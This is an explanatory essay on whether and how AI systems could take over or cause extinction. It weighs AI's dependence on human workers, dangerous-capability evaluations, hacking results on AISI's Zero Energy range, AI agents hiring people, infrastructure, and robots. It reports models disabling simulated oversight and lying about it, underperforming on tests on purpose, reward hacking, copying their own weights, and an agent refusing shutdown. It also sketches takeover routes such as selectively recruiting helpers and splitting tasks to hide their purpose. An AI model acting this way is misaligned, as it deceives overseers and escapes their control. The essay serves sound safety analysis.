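Collier then asked about the thousands of less glamorous products further up the chain, where automating each job is less lucrative. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. Whether she is right greatly affects the odds of full automation. Suppose each of Globaia's 109 stages has a 99% chance (an invented number) of being able to run without people by some date. If the stages are independent, the chance that all of them can is 0.99^109, or about 33%. If one kind of robot can do the human work at every stage, the chance is close to 99%. Lee sees a different awkward task in every industry, which is closer to the independent case.

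### Leaving today's machinery behind

AI might never need to master this supply chain. Cotra thinks AI could first become self-sufficient through something closer to biology. Superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory experiments that eventually produced small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. In her January essay, she imagined AI running inside microscopic machines that doubled in number within hours and were made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so they would not need quartz mines or TSMC.

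Lee does not rule this out, and thinks a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way. But he points out that people have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in many ways and still have no idea how to build a bird that lands on a branch. Learning to make self-healing materials might take decades of a new kind of research. The objections to Drexler's molecular machines apply here too, and a machine that also had to run an advanced AI would be harder to make than one that only copied itself. This route is the main reason Cotra is reluctant to give a long minimum time, and it is also the part of her forecast with the least evidence.

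### How many people does AI need?

AI might need only some people well before it could do without them all. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers keeping an AI population running, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct their manual work. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society in roughly this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hoped people would refuse to accept it.

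He thought a thousand was far too few, even with millions of robots doing most of the physical work. Someone has to climb the telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when the machinery jams. If robots did 99% of each job, the remaining 1% would still be scattered across the world. He guessed such a society would need tens of millions of people, although he later said it could be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions, and Lee did not object.

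These are guesses, but they show how little an AI's dependence on people would protect any one person. If an AI needed 30 million workers, that would be about 0.4% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the true figure depends on whom one counts. Still, an AI could depend on people for decades without needing most of those alive.

Takeover would be much easier if an AI needed only a few thousand people to keep it running. Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries need working societies around them, so an AI would have to control or persuade a large part of the world to keep them at their jobs. A few thousand could live on one guarded site. Cotra worries that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could then keep an AI going while it attacked everyone else. She wants to know whether the number needed is a million, 100,000,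 10,000 or 1,000, and to track it as it shrinks.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee would both watch robots over the next two or three years. Cotra wants a graph of how fast robot hands are improving. If hands stay poor, she would ask whether the obstacle is money, meaning someone could build a great hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how to build one. She also expects clear progress in robots that can cope with small surprises, and would push back her forecast for the robot route if there were none. Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoid robots became cheap, reliable and numerous faster than he expects, even with bad hands, since people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

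A simple way to test Cotra's belief that brains are the main problem is to have a skilled person steer a humanoid robot by remote control. Since a human brain is then in control, if the robot still cannot do a repair, it fails because of its body.

In one likely future, factories fill up with specialised robots bolted to the floor, while few companies buy humanoids. Cotra would count that as progress, because each machine takes over some of the work that people now do to keep AI running. Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential, because someone would still have to carry parts to the robots and repair them. An annual count of the people needed at each stage could show who was right. If specialised machines cut the number from tens of millions to thousands, Lee could still be right that AI needs people, but that need would be much less of a safeguard.

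## Which of the needed skills do today's AI systems have?

An AI system could begin a takeover attempt without any robots, because it could start on computers and get people to do the physical work. An attempt to take over, or to kill everyone, would draw on some mix of these skills:

- hacking, to reach money, computers and machinery that belong to other people
- scientific work, especially in biology, to make a weapon
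- persuasion, to recruit helpers and keep them
- long-range planning, to pursue one aim for months while things go wrong
- coordination among many copies of the system
- independent operation on computers, including the ability to keep running when its owners try to stop it

Some routes require only some of these skills. A system that already ran a country's army could manage without hacking, and one that gained control through ordinary commerce might never need weapons.

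### What experts found missing in February 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest official survey of these skills, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them cause a loss of control. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which is close to what "takeover" means here. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, published on February 3, 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The report left aside the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would need less skill from any single system.

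They found three main gaps. First, agents working alone failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Second, they could not reliably keep themselves running. For example, models could not reliably get past a cloud company's identity checks, which they would have to do to copy themselves onto rented computers. Third, an attempt would require combining many skills in the real world over a long period, which no system at the time could do.

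Models have done some alarming things in laboratories, but rather clumsily. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. A game-playing AI that had failed to answer another player said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Bengio and colleagues note that models behaving this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

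In September 2026, Axios was still citing the February survey as evidence that AI could not yet cause a doomsday. Some of the underlying tests were much older. The survey's chart of self-copying skills, for example, shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in early 2025) and GPT-4o (2024). By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had cited newer research on models that resist shutdown or copy themselves, and on agents with "high levels of cyber autonomy". It recommended continuously monitoring systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they could power agents that carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own.

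### How researchers test for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an AI system can do something harmful, without letting it do the harm. It usually goes like this:

1. Researchers choose a harm and work out which skills it would take.
2. They build a safe substitute, such as a simulated company network or a laboratory task with harmless materials.
3. They give the model a goal, some tools and a budget. They often switch off its safeguards, to learn what it could do if someone removed them.
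4. They run the test several times and compare the results with those of older models, human experts or a danger level that they set in advance.

Some studies instead test whether people do better with AI, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the two halves, as in the trial of novices in the laboratory.

A model can score poorly because the test was badly set up. The model acts through a scaffold, the software that runs its commands, stores its notes and shows it the results. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, or the budget runs out halfway, the model may fail at something it could otherwise have done. Better instructions can also help a model succeed at a task it previously failed.

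The model may also underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. While reasoning through one such test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that this might be a test and considered sabotaging its answers. Researchers now design evaluations to catch this behavior, but they have reduced the problem rather than eliminated it.

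Good test scores can overstate what a model can do in practice. Tests usually have one clear goal, a solution that exists, and no opponent who reacts, but real tasks seldom have all three. Models also find loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Even a low rate can matter to an attacker who can keep trying. At 5% per attempt:

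chance of at least one success in 50 attempts = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The same test score can be very worrying for cybercrime and much less so for takeover. A thief who fails 49 times may lose little but time, whereas an AI system attempting a takeover probably would not get 50 attempts, because people who noticed the first few would respond.

### Hacking

AI's progress has been clearest in hacking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had simulated. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)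 announced that two of that year's models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate sections for the company's offices, its system managers and its researchers. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a weakness for the model to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain an administrator's control over the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give these results:

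| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12)). The models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

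But the network was easier to attack than it should have been. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Automated software watched for intruders, but no security staff were there to respond. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that did not work in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

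However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. According to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, AISI said its findings support OpenAI's "critical" cyber risk rating for these models, a rating the company had not used before.

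AI has also found weaknesses that experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found, working with one researcher. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, cuts the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to 2^64. A computer that could complete 2^64 steps in one second would need about 585 billion years to complete 2^128. No one was using HAWK yet, so the discovery endangered nobody, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

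Actual attacks have been less inventive. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't show how many would have happened without it.

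Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because it can find old weaknesses on a huge scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The article adds that NCSC considers China best placed to carry out such an attack. Horne's explanation is compatible with the results on HAWK and Zero Energy. Criminals and governments have little reason to pay for new methods while the old ones still work.

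Zero Energy ended when a model gained control of one section of one company's network. To take power, an AI system would have to break into many organisations and keep its access for months while their staff looked for it and restored their systems. Its hacking skill might be enough to get in, but Zero Energy did not test whether a model could stay in.

### Science and biology

HAWK was a good target for AI because an attack on a signature scheme needs only thought and computing. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and AI gave the novices in the 2025 trial little help with that. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies still added safeguards to new models that year, after tests before release could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

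The companies said they "could not rule out" the risk because their tests were no longer strong enough to show that a novice with their model couldn't make such a weapon. They had not found that a novice could. Older models gave poor answers to questions about dangerous biology, so a written exam was enough to reassure their makers. When a model passes the exam, someone has to find out whether its answers help in the laboratory, which takes months of work with volunteers. The model is usually out of date by the time the results are in.

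Fattahi (2026) summarizes the survey under the same title, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and highlights its finding that 23% of high-performing AI tools for biology have potential for misuse. This figure counts tools and doesn't measure how much each one would help someone who meant harm, or how many people could use it.

To explain why researchers worry anyway, Grace Huckins, who reports on AI, uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Huckins asks what the cult would have done with a tool that could make a pathogen deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles. Defenders would have to prepare for every possible weapon, because the cult would need only one that worked.

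No AI system is known to be such a tool. Huckins's asymmetry is also weaker for extinction than for mass murder, because humanity survives if one large enough group is well defended or out of reach.

In Larsen's scenario, an AI system tricks a working scientist. We would learn much more about that scenario from a trial that gave trained biologists a late-2026 model and a harmless but difficult task than we did from the trial of novices.

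### Persuasion

Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems on human feedback about the systems' answers. The systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The researchers had not set out to teach this skill, but the training rewarded answers that the evaluators believed, whether or not they were correct.

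An AI system's success at convincing people that an answer is right is weak evidence that it could recruit accomplices. Convincing someone of an answer takes a minute, and that person risks nothing by agreeing. Accomplices would have to break the law, keep quiet about it, and carry on after they had had time to think or talk to a friend.

AI could make up for a low success rate by contacting a great many people, but this would make it harder to stay hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 agrees to help and one in 1,000 reports the approach. If the system contacts ten million people:

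- helpers: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100
- reports: 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

A hundred helpers might be enough to do serious damage, but 10,000 reports would almost certainly start an investigation. To avoid this, the system would have to choose its targets well, perhaps using long private conversations in which people had already revealed their grievances and debts.

An AI system might also find volunteers. Bengio and colleagues note that people are growing more emotionally attached to AI systems, and that some may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. A system would not need to be very persuasive to get help from someone who already thought it deserved freedom.

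### Planning and working alone

The February finding about planning is the most out of date. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for nearly two days without help, and that both Astra models adapted when they met unfamiliar problems. Agents no longer lose track of what they are doing on every long task, at least in technical work where they can check each step. Bengio and colleagues had warned that this weakness might not last, since the length of task that agents could handle was doubling about every seven months.

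*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. At its launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

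That is a more than sixteenfold increase in about a year, though Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Someone who needed five such projects in a row to succeed, with no chance to redo any of them, would be disappointed almost every time:

0.413^5 ≈ 1.2%

The calculation treats the projects as independent and equally hard. An agent that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better, so the ability to recognise bad work may matter as much as the success rate.

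GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's network in every completed run but scored only about 21% on the index. One likely reason is that hacking gives clearer and faster feedback than freelance work. A stolen password either works or it doesn't, and an agent can use each failure to improve its next attempt. On a freelance project, the client's wishes may be vague, and the verdict comes at the end. A takeover would involve both kinds of work. Breaking into a bank resembles Zero Energy. Running a front company for a year, with staff, suppliers and tax inspectors, is more like a long series of freelance projects, except that some of the people involved would be trying to expose the system.

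To work alone, an AI system must also keep running after people object. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the opportunity. A copy outside the laboratory would still need powerful hardware, a way to pay for it, and a way past the cloud company's checks. A human accomplice with a credit card and a passport could provide all three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people might even release a highly independent system deliberately.

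The NCSC said in a statement about recent incidents that frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in some cases with "human-like deceptive behaviour".

How much these skills matter depends on where people deploy the system. Bengio and colleagues list three things to check: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud computers can create new servers as part of its job, but a customer service chatbot cannot, even if it runs on the same model.

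### Many copies working together

Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on copies cooperating, the skill with the least direct evidence. In February, Bengio and colleagues noted concerns that agents might collude or all fail at once, but found little data on either. Zero Energy doesn't settle whether copies can cooperate, because twelve runs that each break into the same network don't show coordination.

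Some parts of teamwork should be easy for copies of one model. They have the same knowledge, can exchange files instantly, and don't compete for promotion as human colleagues do. But they also share the same blind spots, so adding more copies helps less than it might seem. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a task. With ten agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%, if their failures are independent, but still 50% if they always fail together.

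The need for secrecy would make cooperation even harder. Copies that plan together have to exchange messages, which people or other software may read. Each copy could instead try to work out what the others would do, which is easier for identical systems than for human conspirators. But a plan that the copies never discuss is hard to change when something goes wrong. Large groups of agents do have one advantage over their overseers, who can find it difficult to tell which agent made a mistake, or when.

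### Is there a path from these skills to killing everyone?

In September 2026, two journalists at MIT Technology Review answered readers who had asked whether AI would kill them. Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor, thinks an unlucky reader might die in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents, which seems less far-fetched to him than it once did. But he answers no when asked whether AI will kill everyone, according to the Japanese edition of the discussion, *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI destroy humanity?"). In a Turkish version, Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, he says people can invent all kinds of terrible stories, but these have no connection to what the technology can do or where it is going. He worries that such stories lead people to neglect more urgent problems with AI and the companies that make it.

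Huckins, the other journalist, also thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, but is less dismissive. Huckins writes that the people who have warned about this for years are a little eccentric, but that they know a great deal about AI, and their predictions about its abilities and about alignment have proved uncomfortably accurate. That doesn't mean their darkest predictions will come true, but Huckins thinks it is enough reason to take them seriously.

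The evidence supports Heaven on what AI can do now. A system that wanted everyone dead in December 2026 could probably break into many computer networks. It would then need a weapon that no AI system is known to be able to make, accomplices who stayed loyal, and months to work undetected with few mistakes. Business Today, summarizing the discussion, also describes today's systems as far from having the abilities needed to cause extinction.

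His claim about where the technology is going is harder to defend. AISI's specialists built a test that they expected no 2026 model to solve, and two models solved it before the year was over. They were forecasting only one skill, which they measure for a living, a few months ahead. Huckins's argument also has a gap, because someone can be right about how quickly AI will learn to hack and still be wrong about whether it could kill everyone. The forecasts that have come true so far are about work on computers, while most of the obstacles to extinction are in the physical world.

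## How can AI act on the physical world today?

Software can affect the world outside a computer only when a person or machine carries out its instructions, and people can already be hired to do so. According to The Sociable, RAND's 2025 study found that an AI system would need either human help or generally capable robots to act physically.

### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post jobs, choose applicants and pay them. Semafor reported that month that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer.

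People will do odd jobs for strangers without being told why. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that offered €9 to anyone who would walk in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason.

But AI does little of the hiring so far. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings on the site and found that only 72 (about 9%) were labelled as posted by an AI agent. Nobody can check the labels from public data. Only about half the listings were for in-person errands, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, and four people who offered their services there said that no AI had hired them. The site advertises roughly 800,000 profiles, but Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that this figure doesn't show how many people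 have earned anything.

A shop in San Francisco provides better evidence of what an AI employer can do. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop to fill, and told it to make a profit. According to the Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Luna had profiles on three job sites and had written a job description within five minutes. It then interviewed applicants by phone, some of whom did not realise they were talking to an AI, and hired two people. Luna also made mistakes, such as selecting Afghanistan from a menu while trying to hire a painter, and it needed help from its makers with the lease and permits.

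In August, the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna can direct them but cannot hire or fire anyone on its own authority.

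Managing many people at once is harder. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the event. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but that a hundred parallel requests overwhelmed it. An AI system with a secret network of helpers would face many parallel requests, along with people trying to expose it. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

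Money also limits how much help an agent can buy. Pérez Colomé reports that a man in Budapest earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours, or $35 an hour. RentAHuman adds a commission of 18% to payments that it holds until the work is done. At those rates, Luna's whole budget would buy:

$100,000 ÷ ($35 × 1.18) ≈ 2,420 hours

That is about 14 months of work by one full-time employee. An AI system would need far more to build a weapons factory, though much less might be enough for a few crucial errands.

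Human helpers can also get software past barriers. According to Vesti.bg's summary of a CNBC report, the AI assistant company Wajo uses people to make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. Another company, Duckbill, splits tasks into small pieces for its human workers. A malicious agent could split tasks in the same way to hide its purpose, because a courier may not know what is in a parcel. But a person who assembled the parts of a weapon would have a better chance of recognising it. Payments also leave records, and RentAHuman's terms make a human or company client responsible for whatever the agent does. An escaped agent would have to invent such a client or steal somebody's account.

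An AI system might get people to act for it without paying them. In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who had killed himself, sued Google over his son's conversations with its Gemini chatbot (Fortune, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot drew Gavalas into delusions and sent him on violent missions. On one of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, he went to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. Google replied that it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence and that the chatbot had made clear to Gavalas that it was AI (The Spokesman-Review). If the allegations are true, they show that a chatbot can lead a vulnerable person to take dangerous action, but they reveal little about whether AI could recruit people who worked reliably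 and secretly for months.

### Power grids and factories

Power stations, waterworks and factories depend on industrial control systems, computers that read sensors and then open valves, start pumps or trip switches. Whoever controls these computers can move heavy machinery without touching it. The plant's own operators normally control them, so an AI system would have to break in or be given control by a company.

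To damage a plant, an attacker who has broken into its computers must also know what machines they control. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium while showing the operators normal readings, and its designers had to know exactly which machines they were attacking. An AI system could learn a great deal from manuals and stolen plans, but it would have to do this again for each type of plant. Some protections are also purely mechanical, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the software sends.

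Human hackers have already shown that software can black out a region. In December 2015, they took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the power by hand within hours.

AI could make such attacks more common and let them hit many places at once. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Los Angeles Times reported that this could include hacks into power grids, water systems and transport. Some experts it cited find a takeover of the entire internet far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Repair crews could not visit every substation in a country on the same day, so a blackout across hundreds of companies would last longer than Ukraine's. But the models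 that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, gained control of only one company's research network, which is much less than controlling equipment at hundreds of power companies.

### Automated laboratories

Robots in an automated laboratory measure out liquids, heat samples and run tests. An AI system can study the results and choose the next experiment, and it can do this from anywhere in the world if the laboratory takes orders over a network. People still have to stock the chemicals, clear jams and throw out the waste. The owner can refuse customers or individual orders.

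Soares's scenario, in which AI creates new organisms in such a laboratory, requires the AI to evade or deceive the laboratory's owner. An AI that broke into the laboratory's computers would still lack any materials the laboratory does not stock. One that placed its order openly would have to make dangerous work look legitimate, which may be easier than it sounds, because the same experiment can serve good and bad ends. In 2026, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal on making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic said that such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. A laboratory that received the same proposal would also have to judge whether to help, perhaps with less information about the customer.

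### Drones and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Such weapons are useful to armies because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. If the drone's software can finish an attack alone, jamming the link doesn't stop it.

The software that steers a drone to its target can be quite narrow. It can recognise a tank and steer towards it without doing any planning for the wider war or for taking over the world. The greater danger would come from a more general system that assigned targets to a whole fleet, or from an attacker who broke into the computers that send the drones their software updates.

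Whoever gained control of a fleet this way would still depend on soldiers to charge the batteries, load the explosives and carry the drones to the launch site. Hijacked drones that were already armed and airborne could kill many people, but to attack again they would need new batteries and explosives, which their crews would be unlikely to provide. An army that automated its depots as well as its drones would remove this limit.

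Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, most countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution on them, but the Assembly's resolutions do not oblige any army to change its weapons. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a new law to keep the use of force under human control.

### Nuclear command

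RAND's researchers found that strict safeguards keep AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present". According to The Sociable, their warning for the near future is about governments putting AI models into the decision chain, the series of judgements and orders that leads to a launch. They thought an AI system that took control without permission would most likely do so through computer connections, later, when the safeguards had weakened.

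Several governments have said that the final decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with people. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus on this. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

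At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on every nuclear power to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

These promises are hard to check. Herbert Lin (2025), a researcher at Stanford University, thinks states are unlikely to reach international agreements limiting AI in this field, because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Software is harder to verify than missile numbers, because a government could change it the day after inspectors left.

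A promise about the final decision also leaves out many of the steps that lead up to it. A president who alone can order a launch still relies on satellites, radar and advisers to know whether enemy missiles are coming. If AI misinterprets the warning data, the president might order a launch in response to an attack that never happened, without breaking the country's promise. Lin therefore looks at each use separately, and counts uses with minimal stakes and enough time for human review among the less risky ones. By that standard, using AI to schedule missile silo maintenance is much safer than using it to judge, within minutes, whether an attack has begun.

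Governments may still want AI in these systems because it could help them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of experts who saw considerable room for policies to limit the dangers of AI in nuclear command, but who also discussed how AI could reduce nuclear risks. A system that spotted false alarms more reliably than people would help, but it would also give officials a reason to trust its next warning, even if that warning were false.

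### What robots can do

AI systems that could use robots for physical work would need fewer human helpers. As Lee noted, humanoid robots are better at walking and dancing than at handling objects. A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, and engineers can let it practise millions of steps in simulation. Handling objects is less predictable, because a towel can bunch up in many ways and a plug may need a slight push in the right direction.

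Figure and Tesla, two companies that make humanoid robots, hope that robots will learn to use their hands from large amounts of video. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks says he thinks the companies have misunderstood why learning from data worked for speech, images and text. In each case, engineers had first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. For speech, they built on decades of work by telephone companies, which had learned how much of a voice they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so a video of a hand at work leaves out much of what guides the hand.

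A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kind, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

Robots can already learn some household jobs from human demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a model learns to copy the movements. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, estimates that robots trained this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to thread a needle. Holson has proposed a robot Olympics of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out.

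Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he competes with the humanoid makers for investors' money. The match experiment doesn't depend on his opinion, but it also partly supports his opponents, because the woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. A robot that was four times slower than a person but worked 24 hours a day would do three-quarters as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. That might be enough for an AI system that didn't need the work done quickly, provided the robot's mistakes didn't break anything.

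Other sensors and better software could partly make up for the missing sense of touch, and touch sensors are improving. Brooks describes an MIT device in which a person's gloved hand steers a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. People can also change objects to suit robots. Brooks notes that soft parcel packaging developed alongside robots that lift things with suction cups, so the robots could handle parcels without human-like fingers. Most repair work can't be adapted this way, because the pipes and cables are already in place.

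A recent trial suggests that software is a large part of the problem even when a robot only has to get around. Dimensional, a San Francisco startup, wants AI agents to control robots with little human help. In October 2026, it advertised for people to steer robot dogs through the city, and compared their performance with that of AI agents controlling the same machines. The agents still struggled, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*. Since the bodies were the same, the difference must come from the controller, which fits Cotra's suspicion that robots mainly lack good brains. But the workers also had to be able to carry about 15 kilograms, because the dogs sometimes overheated or stopped working and had to be brought back. Better software would not necessarily fix that, so Lee's worry about durability still applies.

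### Keeping control of a machine

An AI system has access to a machine if it can make the machine act. It holds the machine if it can keep doing so after people cut the power, change the passwords or send in a repair crew. Nearly all the examples above are of access alone. The hackers in Ukraine had access to the grid, but they could not stop engineers from restoring power by closing switches by hand.

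During the test, one of the journalists asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal is evidence about Vendo's motives, but Vendo had no way to stop its owners from switching off the computer.

Luna's control of its shop is equally weak. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total. By August the shop had not made a profit. Andon Labs could take the shop away from Luna just by cancelling the card and stopping the rent payments. An AI system with more money could last longer, but it could still lose access to its bank accounts or the people it pays to help.

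An AI system could do some kinds of lasting harm with only brief access to weapons or laboratories, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch or collect a virus once it has spread. That makes such access more dangerous than access to a shop or a power grid, even if people regain control within the hour. A takeover, however, would require lasting control of many machines at once. The system would need its power supply guarded and its equipment repaired. Because today's robots are limited, it would depend on people for most of that work, and they could change their minds about helping.

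## When might AI match or exceed people at the mental work?

If AI matched skilled people at mental work, it might solve many of the engineering problems that now make it depend on people for physical work. Forecasts of when AI will reach that level often start from a chart by METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where Cotra works.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

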